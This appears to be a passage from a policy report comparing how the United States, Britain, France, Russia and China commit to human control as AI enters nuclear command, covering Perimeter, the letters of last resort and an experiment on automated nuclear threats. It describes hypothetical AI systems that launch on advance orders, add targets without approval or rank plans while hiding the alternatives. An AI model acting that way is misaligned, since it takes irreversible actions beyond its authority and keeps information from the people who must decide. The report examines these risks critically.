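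The rule stops a rogue or confused officer but gives the crew no say in the president's decision. McGuire says the government is highly confident that its people would carry out a presidential order, and that they train extensively to do so. Vaddi acknowledges the Cold War stories of officers who doubted an alarm and refused to act, but says nuclear states have since tried to build systems that don't leave one person in that position. A crew that turns its keys performs a positive human action, but it probably exercises no judgement beyond checking the codes.

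### Is sole authority human control?

Vaddi makes the best case for leaving the decision to a human. He argues that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, and that the American system was designed for the president to make it as a human, drawing on experience and feelings. If calculation were enough, he says, the government could have fed a war plan into a computer long before modern AI. McGuire adds that the only drawback of keeping the president in charge is a few very stressful minutes, while removing human decision-making would add a large risk for little benefit. The president can refuse every recommendation and is the only elected person in the chain.

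The opposing argument is that those few minutes may be too short for meaningful human control. Nobody can overrule a president who misreads the warning or panics. The president can order the whole force to fire without anyone's consent, even though the government won't leave a junior officer alone with a launch switch. The committee mentions periodic calls to limit the president's authority.

Requiring a second official to sign the order would answer part of this objection. That official could stop a reckless president, but would be less of a safeguard against bad data, because both would probably see the same data. Getting the second signature would also take time. A separate source of evidence would do more than a second official to address the bad data that AI might introduce into the warning system.

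Sole authority can therefore be meaningful control in a slow crisis, when a president has hours to question advisers and ask for other plans. In the half-hour scenario, the president can surely refuse, but may lack the information and time to judge whether to do so.

### What the wording allows in the four test cases

The following is a reading of the published texts, not a statement of how the US government would apply them.

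In the warning case, all the American texts allow a model to analyse satellite and radar data. The 2022 review seems to require a person in the loop before a critical warning reaches the president, so a model could not alert the president directly in place of the teams that now report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Those teams could still rely heavily on the model, because the review doesn't require a separate source of evidence. The 2026 wording supports the same result but might accept a person at a less important point in the informing stage. Section 1638 doesn't require a person at that stage, and neither would the Senate committee's ban.

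US policy is more permissive about AI that recommends options. Vaddi names this as a possible use of AI, and Congress welcomed more efficient planning. Ranking strike plans for a president looks critical under the 2022 review, so a planner should at least approve the ranking. A planner who approved the top three plans without seeing the rest might still satisfy the review's wording, which gives the president no right to see what the software left out.

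The American wording is strictest when the president gives the order in advance. If a machine then fires the missiles without anyone acting at the time, no human is in the loop for execution, and there is no positive human action after the order. A defender of such a system could argue that the president's earlier instruction counts as human involvement, but that would make the promise to keep a human in the loop for execution almost meaningless.

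A partly automated version is harder to rule out. Suppose the machine detects the destruction of Washington and automatically sends a valid launch order in the absent president's name, and two officers turn their keys. The 2022 review should forbid this, because sending the order is an action critical to execution and no human controls it. Section 1638 is less clear, because the officers have performed positive actions, and they might count as the human in the loop under the 2026 report. By dropping "all actions critical to", the administration may have weakened the promise in the kind of case it was meant to prevent.

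The same difference matters for retargeting. In Vaddi's scenario, the president approves one option, and autonomous systems already in the region then strike their assigned targets without separate approval. He stresses that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now and that he is looking decades ahead. Software that only redistributes missiles among approved targets could probably satisfy all the texts if an officer confirmed the change. Software that adds a city target without human approval should fail the 2022 test, because choosing what to destroy is surely critical to executing the decision. Under the 2026 report, however, a government could claim that a human was in the loop because a crew launched the missile.

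## Britain and France: political control and the president's personal decision

Britain and France signed the 2022 joint paper with the United States, so they have also promised human control over the actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. But in their own statements, they mostly describe who holds the power to decide, which is the prime minister in Britain and the president in France. They explain much less about how far software may shape what that leader is told, or how it may carry out the leader's orders.

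### "Human political control"

In June 2022, a few weeks before the joint paper, the UK government published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. In a paragraph on nuclear weapons near the end, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

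"Political" is the most informative word in the promise. A launch controlled only by naval officers would seem to break it, because they are human but not politicians. British governments have long explained political control by the rule that only the prime minister can authorise the use of the country's nuclear weapons. The promise applies "at all times", so it has no exception for war. "Control of our nuclear weapons" could also include where the weapons are and how ready they are, as well as the decision to fire them.

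None of this restricts AI directly. The government allowed for AI anywhere in its strategic systems as long as politicians stay in control, but didn't say what a machine would have to do for them to lose that control. A prime minister who orders a launch because of a false attack warning from a machine-learning model still has political control of the weapons. The government may have left this open deliberately. In the same passage, it warned that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation", but hoped that AI would also allow more complex modelling and better-informed decisions, making miscalculation less likely. Those benefits would come from using AI to inform the people who decide.

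Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found that the British government insists on political control in its official documents but doesn't explore how it might adopt AI in its nuclear systems. She also quotes the Ministry of Defence's prediction, in its strategy, that new technologies will probably "compress decision times dramatically" and often require "responses at machine speed". The prediction was about warfare in general, but if it also holds for a nuclear crisis, a prime minister could keep formal control of the weapons but have too little time to exercise it well.

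### Parliament's question and the government's answer

In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee was particularly worried about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, because of the flaws in current AI systems and the danger of escalation. It recommended that the government lead international efforts to prohibit this use of AI.

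Taken literally, this would keep AI out of early warning and communications as well as the launch decision. The committee may not have wanted to go that far. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence "may feed into political and military decisions", and said the danger lay in handing the decisions themselves to AI.

In evidence on the UK Parliament website, one of the committee's witnesses called it extremely dangerous to use AI in "pre-delegation", arranging a launch in advance so that it needs no fresh decision from the leader. The witness also warned against "dead hands", systems that would retaliate after the leadership had died. The witness thought that keeping humans in charge of the weapons was not enough unless the information they received was sound.

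The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) addressed the nuclear recommendation in one paragraph. It repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word and said Britain would keep promoting international dialogue on the risks, but it neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition.

Ministers were much blunter elsewhere in the same document, where they refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons because people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. A prohibition on AI in nuclear command would also need definitions, and it would rule out the better-informed decisions the government had hoped for in 2022. Either problem could explain why ministers avoided the question of a prohibition, but they gave no reason.

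Another promise in the reply partly covers the informing stage. The UK government committed itself to "meaningful human control" of AI-enabled military systems in general, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". This should apply to early-warning software, which is presumably a military system. However, the government counts as "involvement" every point in a system's life at which qualified people use their judgement to influence or limit what the system does. Some of those people are far removed from the system's users, so an engineer who set a warning model's alarm threshold three years before a crisis might count.

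The government added that the right degree of human involvement depends on the setting, and that a high-speed air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. A ministry could use the same reasoning to justify automating more of missile warning, which is also a high-speed task, although a mistake there would do far more harm than one in air defence.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept its Conservative predecessor's nuclear promise. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*, the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated it and added that research was under way on the risks of using AI in sensitive defence work. His colleague Lord Coaker gave much the same answer without naming any projects. He confirmed that politicians would stay in control whatever AI the systems contained. The UK Defence Journal reported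 his answer under the headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, which is stronger than anything he is quoted as promising.

Parliament has few ways of checking this. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) examines "fail-safe" measures, the safeguards against accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. It found only one recent case of Parliament publicly addressing nuclear safety and security, when Lord Browne asked whether Britain planned a review like the one the United States carried out under President Biden. A Ministry of Defence group appears to monitor weaknesses across the whole British deterrent, but its work is so secret that outsiders cannot tell whether it examines AI.

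### The 2025 review and the 2026 report

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 is relevant to the promise mainly because of a change in Britain's nuclear weapons. Since 1998, these have been carried only on submarines, but Berghofer describes the review as bringing back an airborne component. Later that month, the government announced that it would buy F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs and join NATO's nuclear mission with them.

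The 2022 promise covers "our nuclear weapons", which may not include an American bomb carried by a British aircraft. Under NATO's rule, such a mission needs the approval of the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and the authorisation of both the American president and the British prime minister. More politicians would therefore have to agree to such a strike than to one from a British submarine. But they would depend on information from several countries, and a promise about British strategic systems doesn't cover software run by an ally.

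Britain also prepared a national report for the 2026 Review Conference. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists a 2025 draft in its index, *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. Berghofer notes that, of the five states, only Britain and France opened their drafts to discussion at that meeting. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 comparison of the five states cites the 2026 reports of the United States, Russia and France, but for Britain it still relies on the 2022 strategy, the joint paper and a non-binding text from a 2024 summit on military AI that repeats the joint paper's wording. The 2022 strategy therefore remains the clearest guide to what Britain has promised on its own.

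### The prime minister and the letters of last resort

The prime minister's authority over nuclear weapons rests on the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name without an act of Parliament. The House of Commons can force out a prime minister it no longer trusts, but it could not do so in the few minutes a missile would take to arrive.

By published accounts, a prime minister's order would go to the naval headquarters at Northwood, outside London, where staff would authenticate it and send it to the submarine on patrol. Officers on board would authenticate it again, and it would take several people to launch a missile. The same accounts suggest that British missiles have no electronic lock that needs a code from shore. Berghofer reports that the US Navy added coded control devices to its own Trident missiles in the late 1990s, after an official review of safeguards.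 Without such a lock, Britain relies more on its crews to meet the "never" half of the always/never requirement, but a crew can still fire if everyone ashore is dead.

Each new prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort" by hand, one for each missile submarine, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board and is destroyed unread when the prime minister leaves office. Most of what is publicly known about the letters comes from former prime ministers and officials who spoke to the historian Peter Hennessy and to journalists. By their accounts, a prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to put the submarine under an ally's command or to use their own judgement. Prime ministers reportedly also name deputies to decide if they are killed, so the commander would need the letter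 only if the deputies were also dead or out of reach.

Before opening the safe, the commander has to establish that the government is no longer functioning. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

This is close to the advance-order case, with a naval officer in place of the machine. A human wrote the order, and another human decides whether its conditions apply and leads the crew that carries it out. But no living leader makes the decision, and the prime minister may have written the letter years earlier, in their first days in office, without knowing who would attack or why.

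A letter that a commander acts on after the prime minister who wrote it has died is hard to reconcile with a promise of political control "at all times". If the letter counts as political control, a computer that carried out the same letter would seem to satisfy the promise too, because the political part is writing the letter. If it doesn't count, Britain breaks the promise as soon as a commander acts on it. The government could reply that "human" requires people to carry out the order as well as write it, but "human political control" more naturally means control by human politicians.

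Britain's clearest commitment against a "dead hand" is in its joint paper with France and the United States, and its national promise adds little to it. The joint paper calls for human control over executing the decision. A commander who weighs the evidence and gives the order to fire provides that control, but a computer doing the same job does not.

A letter that leaves the decision to the commander creates the opposite difficulty. The commander then has full control, including the freedom to refuse, but the prime minister has decided only to delegate the choice.

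The commander has more time than a prime minister facing a missile from Kaliningrad, because a hidden submarine need not fire quickly. But the commander's information would probably be much worse, since a silent radio could mean a destroyed capital or a broken aerial. A navy might therefore want software that combined the surviving signals and estimated whether any government remained. The commander would still open the safe and order the launch, but would be relying on the software to judge whether a government remained, and the whole instruction depends on that. The national promise would allow this, but under the joint paper a person should control that assessment, because it is surely critical to executing the order.

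### The French president's authority

France's official account gives the president an even more personal role. The French Ministry of Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a public information brochure, describes the president as the only person who decides whether to use the nuclear forces. The president also sets the doctrine, the size of the arsenal and the level of alert, and can send orders to the forces directly. The ministry traces this authority to the president's election by direct universal suffrage.

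The legal basis for the French president's nuclear authority begins with the 1958 constitution, which makes the president head of the armed forces. In 1962, voters approved direct presidential elections, and in January 1964 a decree established that the strategic air forces, then France's only nuclear force, would act on the president's order. Today the rules are in the Defence Code, which the government can amend in this area by decree, so they are easier to change than a statute but firmer than a statement in a strategy paper.

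The code also provides for what the French call governmental control. The president must be sure that the weapons are protected, that nobody can use them except as the president has directed, and that only the president can give the final order. The French Ministry of Armed Forces says the prime minister is responsible to the president for these safeguards. The prime minister therefore oversees them but has no vote on whether to fire.

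According to Berghofer, France has separate chains of command for keeping its nuclear weapons secure and for carrying out an order to use them. In principle, anyone who wanted to misuse a weapon would have to get past people who answer to different commanders. A special unit of the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, helps keep the weapons secure. The French parliament receives information about these arrangements, whereas Britain has no single document that sets out its own.

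France used the term "political control" for this system well before Britain applied it to AI. In a report for the 2015 Review Conference, France listed political control of nuclear weapons as a basic element of its deterrence and explained that only the president could decide to use them. The French and British expressions therefore mean much the same thing. Both were designed, before AI became a concern, to keep generals and allies away from the decision.

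Allies have recently become the more pressing concern. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger arsenal and offered some European partners closer nuclear cooperation, called "dissuasion avancée", or forward deterrence (analysed in Fayet 2026, *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*). At the Review Conference that spring, France denied that this cooperation involved sharing the ultimate decision, its planning or its execution.

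That list leaves out the informing stage. A partner might supply radar data or an assessment of an attack without taking part in the planning, the decision or the execution. If the partner's software produced the assessment, the French president would still decide alone, but would be relying on a program that no French official controlled.

### What France has said about AI

France's national report to the 2026 Review Conference has a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. According to the Arms Control Association, France recalled the 2022 joint commitment there, which covers "all actions critical to" informing and executing such decisions. The section therefore includes both that commitment and the rule about who decides. France's report came in the same year that the United States dropped the words "all actions critical to" from its own version of the commitment.

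Besides the report, the association lists the joint paper and the 2024 summit text that Britain also endorsed. All the French statements it cites therefore repeat or recall wording that France agreed with others. The association quotes no French national commitment specifically about AI and nuclear weapons like the one Britain made in 2022. France may still have one, since a ministry can set rules for its own engineers without announcing them.

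The closest French text on machines and lethal force is an April 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, which concerns weapons in general. It was published by the defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister. The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules beyond the limits set for it and act without any human commander assessing the situation. It advised France to renounce such weapons, which was already the government's position. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, on conditions intended to keep them under human command.

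The distinction works poorly for the machine in the advance-order case. It would fire without a commander assessing the situation, but it would follow fixed rules and a fixed list of targets. Because it could not rewrite its own rules, it might not count as fully autonomous, so France's renunciation might not apply to it. It would probably fail the conditions for partly autonomous weapons, since no commander could intervene once the capital was destroyed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has a similar weakness, because its test is who selected the targets. Officials and advisers in both countries were thinking of sophisticated battlefield weapons, but a nuclear "dead hand" could be quite simple.

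### The two systems compared

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order nuclear use | Prime minister | President |
| Basis of that authority | Royal prerogative | Constitution and Defence Code |
| Electoral mandate | Depends on the support of the House of Commons | Directly elected |
| Public account of the safeguards | No single document | Governmental control, in the Defence Code |
| If the leader is killed | Deputies, then the letters, by published accounts | The constitution provides for an interim president; little is public about the nuclear arrangements |
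| Own wording on AI | Human political control, regardless of any use of AI | Recalls the 2022 joint commitment |

France's promise about AI is less explicit than Britain's, but its rules about the order to fire are more explicit and may be a stronger safeguard at the deciding stage. If only the president can give the order, no computer can, whatever technology it uses. Britain's term, "political control", is looser, because a politician can control a system by setting it up and leaving it alone.

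The French appeal to direct election is also a reason to exclude machines, however well they perform. A program might one day estimate the consequences of a strike better than any president, but nobody would have elected it. The same argument counts against a submarine commander told to use their own judgement. It also raises a difficulty for France if the president dies, because the constitution makes the president of the Senate interim president, and the public did not choose that person for the job.

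In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France stated that their nuclear forces are independent "but can be coordinated", as Arms Control Today's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* recounts. A joint steering group first met in Paris that December. If coordination ever led to shared planning software, each leader would still decide separately, but an error in the software could mislead both at once.

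### The four test cases

These are again readings of the published texts, not accounts of how either government would act.

In the warning case, neither country's national wording would stop a machine-learning model from analysing the data and reporting an attack. The joint paper would require human control over that report, because a warning of attack must be critical to informing the leader. Neither state has promised that the leader will have a second source of evidence. The French Ministry of Armed Forces says the president relies on an "autonomous" assessment of the threat, but "autonomous" here means independent of other countries, so a French model running on French data would qualify even if nobody could explain its conclusions.

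Both leaders are under less pressure than an American president to act on such a report, because neither country has missiles in silos. Each country keeps at least one armed missile submarine at sea at all times, and Britain's are normally at several days' notice to fire. The letters reduce the pressure further in Britain, because a prime minister who has written one does not need to launch on an uncertain warning just to make sure somebody can retaliate.

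France's wording protects the president a little more in the options case. The ministry describes the president as choosing the effects that the forces should produce, which is more than picking a plan from a list. If officials followed this wording closely, the president would decide what a strike was for before software looked for ways to achieve it. French doctrine also includes a nuclear warning, a limited strike meant to restore deterrence before any larger one. A model that scored plans by the damage they caused might rank the warning near the bottom, but a president familiar with the doctrine would know to ask for it.

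A British prime minister could ask for other plans too, but "human political control" does not include a right to see any plans the software left out. Under the joint paper, a person should control the ranking in either country if ranking counts as critical.

The French rule, like the British promise, does not clearly exclude a machine that acts on an order given in advance. A machine that fired after Paris was destroyed could be said to follow an order the president had already given, just as a machine in a British submarine could be said to follow the prime minister's letter. The joint paper rules out both machines but not the British letters.

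Both countries' national texts are most useful in the retargeting case. In France, governmental control includes ensuring that the forces are used only in accordance with the president's directives. Software that added a target the president had not approved would violate that requirement, whether or not anyone called it AI. The British promise covers control of the weapons themselves, and it is hard to argue that politicians control a warhead sent to a city they did not choose. This matters in practice because Britain has not kept its missiles aimed at any country since 1994 and would have to load targets before a strike. Software could help prepare that data, or move missiles between approved targets, if officers checked the result before launch. As a further safeguard, the French president can recall aircraft until the crew releases the missile.

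## Russia: decisive human judgement and the Perimeter system

Russia was the last of the five to promise a human role in nuclear decisions, almost four years after Britain, France and the United States. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter is closer than Britain's letters of last resort to a machine acting on an advance order, which makes it a difficult case for interpreting the Russian promise.

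### The 2026 statement

Russia made the promise in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference. Nikolai Sokov, writing in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), dates the advance version to 2 March. Russia told the conference in late April that it had submitted the report.

Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article, gives an English version of the passage. Russia first states that under its military doctrine and deterrence policy, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It then promises "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control" by the top military and political leadership. It calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress.

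The Arms Control Association uses an unofficial machine translation that differs in two places, where human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" and the leadership exercises "strict oversight". The first difference barely matters, but the second might, because a leader who oversees an automatic system has less power over it than one who controls it. "Oversight" and "control" probably both translate *kontrol*, which often means checking or supervision. If so, "oversight" is the safer reading, and Russia has promised less than "control" suggests to an English reader.

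Russia's promise could cover warning and planning as well as launch, since it refers to "the field of nuclear weapons". But Russia doesn't specify the stages at which human judgement has to be decisive, so it could claim to keep the promise with a human at only one of them. The passage doesn't mention AI explicitly, though "technological progress" could include it. Russia refers to the "military and political" leadership, so generals can do some of the supervising, whereas Britain promised control by politicians.

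The newsletter Strategic Simplicity reported not having seen the line in any earlier Russian document. It expressed hope that Russia might now accept similar language at the Review Conference, but Russia objected to it there.

### Human control, but not "meaningful" human control

In December 2024, Russia gave the United Nations its views on military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human who decides to use force bears responsibility. It also listed several ways to exercise that control.

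However, Russia opposed using several popular terms in international agreements, objecting that international law does not clearly define them. These included "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "forms and degree of human involvement", as well as technical qualities such as traceability and explainability.

This argument is stronger than it may seem, because a state that signs a treaty needs to know what it is giving up. Suppose a treaty required meaningful human control over missile warning, and one government had an officer look at the computer's report for thirty seconds. The government could claim to comply, its rival could accuse it of cheating, and inspectors would have no rule for deciding who was right. Nor would they be given access to nuclear command systems. States that read "meaningful human control" strictly would give up useful software,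 while others would keep theirs and call their control meaningful.

A vague rule could also exclude systems that reduce harm. Vorontsov (2026), who led the Russian delegation at the UN Disarmament Commission in April, said that new military technology can improve compliance with humanitarian law as well as create risks. The United States and Britain have also been cautious. The Pentagon never defined "appropriate" levels of human judgement, and British ministers refused to define autonomous weapons.

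Negotiators can define an undefined term in the treaty. Russia's own terms are no clearer. Its 2026 report uses the phrase "human involvement and judgment", which closely resembles two of the phrases Russia rejected in 2024. Russia could reply that a national report is not an agreement, so its wording doesn't need the same precision. But without that precision, the promise can't be tested, because nobody can describe a system that would clearly break it.

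More openness about the systems would help, but Russia is sceptical of that too. Sokov quotes it as arguing that "mechanical enhancement of transparency" is not an unquestionable way to reduce strategic risks. Outsiders therefore lack both a standard for judging Russia's systems and the facts they would need to apply one. Russia has a good reason not to sign a treaty full of undefined terms, but it has no such reason for leaving its own terms undefined.

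### How Perimeter was meant to work

The best-known public account of Perimeter is a 2009 article in *Wired* by the journalist Nicholas Thompson. He relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, summarise Thompson's account, which has five steps:

1. Activation. A senior official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then, it lies dormant.

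2. Checking for explosions. The system uses radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.

3. Checking for leaders. If it detects an explosion, it tests its communications link to the leadership. If the link still works, it leaves the decision to them.

4. Transferring authority. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too. It then gives launch authority to the duty officers in a protected bunker, who would normally need an order from above.

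5. Command rockets. If the officers decide to retaliate, they launch rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that have survived, even if the attack has destroyed the communications network on the ground. By some accounts, the surviving missiles then fire without any action by their own crews.

None of these steps needs machine learning. The second and third follow fixed rules that an engineer could have written in the 1970s, but they replace a judgement that a British submarine commander would have to make in person. This fits a point in Saltini's summary of her research on the five states, that the design of a command network matters more than the sophistication of its AI.

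### Testimony and legend

The system Yarynich described differs from the popular legend, in which Perimeter is always on and fires the whole Soviet arsenal by itself. The nickname "Dead Hand" fits the legend better. The journalist David Hoffman, who also interviewed Yarynich, reported in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand* that Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic system but settled on one with officers in a bunker.

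The evidence for the officers' role comes mostly from testimony rather than published documents. Yarynich was in a position to know, but other Soviet veterans who spoke to a Pentagon contractor in the early 1990s gave conflicting accounts of how automatic the system was.

Even less is public about Perimeter's present state. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and had been improved. Both men had reason to make Russia's deterrent sound robust, and no independent evidence confirms what they said. Outsiders don't know whether the officers still make the final decision, or whether newer software has replaced the old rules.

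### Perimeter as an advance order

In the advance-order case, a machine both determines that the capital has been destroyed and fires the missiles. In Yarynich's description, Perimeter only determines that the capital has been destroyed, and the officers decide whether to fire.

The officers are therefore in the loop and can refuse, but they may have little to base a refusal on. They would know what the sensors had reported and that nobody in Moscow was answering. If a fault had cut the link and the sensors had mistaken an industrial accident for a nuclear explosion, the officers might have no way to find out. Using several kinds of sensor makes such a mistake less likely, but it doesn't give the officers meaningful human control, because they would still lack evidence of their own.

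Russia could argue that this arrangement satisfies its 2026 statement, since the officers' decision is both human and decisive. That argument would be harder to make if Russia removed the officers, because the only human act would then be switching the system on. This act would be decisive in the sense that nothing could fire without it, but the person would have judged the launch rule in advance rather than the situation in which it was applied. The strongest textual objection is that Russia promised human involvement and judgement "on an ongoing basis", which it would not meet if the last human judgement came before the attack.

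Russia's promise of strict control by the top leadership is harder to reconcile with Perimeter, even in the version that includes officers, because the system transfers authority only when its data indicate that those leaders are dead. Britain's promise of political control "at all times" raises the same difficulty.

Strategic Simplicity also quotes Russia's report as stating that control over its nuclear weapons is "centralized in all cases and on a permanent basis" and that Russia does not transfer this control to anyone. The statement was about Russian weapons in Belarus, so "anyone" probably means another state. Taken literally, though, it rules out a machine that passes launch authority to officers in a bunker.

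### The case for automatic retaliation

An enemy might attack if it believed that killing a few leaders would paralyse a country's nuclear forces. A system that can retaliate without those leaders removes this reason to attack.

Yarynich also argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of launching before the attacking warheads landed. If the warning was false, the system would detect no explosions and do nothing, which is an advantage over launch on warning.

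In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, proposed a similar system for the United States. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes their argument that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They were concerned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike. The paper also mentions a later article in which they repeated the proposal.

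Time pressure is a weaker argument for automation in the United States than in Russia. American submarines at sea can wait to retaliate. They still need an order from someone with the authority to give it, but clear rules of succession and better-protected communications could provide that without a machine. Russia keeps more of its force on land, where an enemy might find it. ChinaTalk draws the same contrast in introducing its interview with Vaddi and McGuire, which it says will explain why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

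Any automatic system can also fail. In 1983 a Soviet officer judged that a computer's report of American missiles was false. Perimeter would not have launched on that report, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. A system designed to launch before incoming missiles land would have to act on such reports.

AI adds other ways to fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on. The system would also have to resist false inputs from an enemy, which developers have found very hard to achieve. Bad inputs can also come from a country's own officials. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to their alarm over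 a NATO exercise in 1983.

An enemy might also try to disable the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams of officers, officials and academics had a way to hack into their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An automatic system meant to deter an attack might therefore encourage one if an enemy thinks it can switch the system off.

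Finally, a retaliation system deters only an enemy who knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and most Americans could not have heard of it until Blair described it in the *New York Times* in 1993. The secrecy made sense if Perimeter was meant mainly to calm Soviet leaders in a crisis, but not if it was meant mainly to deter the United States.

### Does automation make a threat more convincing?

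Perimeter was meant to retaliate after an attack on the homeland. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could use automation more aggressively, to deter others from defending a country it had invaded. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A computer takes no account of that danger unless someone programs it to, so a leader might make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine.

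They tested this on three groups in Britain: 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Participants first read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear use. They then read an explicit threat of a nuclear strike, in which either humans kept control of the weapons or an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one of these two explicit threats, while the MPs read both in random order.

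The explicit threats worked better than the vague one, whether or not they were automated. In the first public survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% to 56%, and support for ignoring it fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation had a smaller and less consistent effect. The table uses figures from the 2025 preprint to compare the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control. The peer-reviewed version is Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*.

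| Measure | Public, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to ignore the threat | 20% strongly opposed ignoring it, against 10.9% | About 9 points less likely to support ignoring it |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | 1.61 points higher, not statistically significant |

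The second public survey used milder wording, leaving out the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to ignore it was no longer statistically significant.

These are percentage points, not percentages. A nine-point fall in MPs' support from 50% to 41%, for example, would be a relative drop of 18%. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports the MPs' result as "about 9%" and describes it as greater support for withdrawing from Estonia's defence. But the question was only about using missiles and strike aircraft, which MPs could oppose while still supporting other military help.

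Oddly, MPs became less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and preferred not to gamble. They might also have found backing down easier to justify to voters.

The experiment is weak evidence about what a government would do. Only 117 MPs took part, the crisis was imaginary, and in a real one the prime minister would decide. Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. This removed the biggest practical obstacle to such a threat, which is that a real adversary might suspect a bluff. Because the threat concerned an invasion, the results are little help in judging whether Perimeter deters an attack on Russia itself. They do suggest that automation might tempt a leader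 who wants to coerce others, though Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they are not recommending it.

### Reading the Russian texts against the test cases

Russia's 2026 statement would allow a machine-learning model to report an attack in the warning case, as long as human judgement remained decisive at some point in the process. The president's choice to respond might meet that condition. Russia hasn't promised the president more time or a second source of evidence. It also opposed making explainability an international requirement, although an officer would need an explanation to challenge the model's report.

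In the options case, the president's authority to decide covers the choice among the plans on the list. Strict supervision by the military leadership could extend to the software that ranks them, but Russia has not said that it does. A general could also supervise the software without seeing the plans it left out.

The statement does not clearly exclude a machine that acts on an advance order. It is easiest to reconcile with a Perimeter system that still has its officers. If the system no longer has them, the words "on an ongoing basis" are the only part of the statement that might exclude it.

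The translation matters most in the retargeting case. If the leadership has promised strict control, software should not be able to add a target without the leadership's approval. If it has promised only oversight, setting the software's rules and monitoring it might be enough. The question could arise in practice with unmanned weapons such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. McGuire says American officials have long worried that Poseidon could lead to accidental use or escalation. If such a weapon could change its target after launch, Russia could still claim that the president's order to launch was the decisive human judgement.

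## China: human control of the decision and human responsibility

China made its clearest promise about nuclear decisions jointly with the United States. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise covers the decision, but not the information behind it or the execution of the order. A year later, China published a broader statement on military AI that called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" but did not mention nuclear weapons.

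### The sentence agreed in Lima

The Lima sentence is much narrower than the 2022 joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, which also covers informing and executing the decision. Xi and Biden also did not specify which human they meant. By agreeing to "maintain" human control, they implied that both countries already had it, so neither had to change anything.

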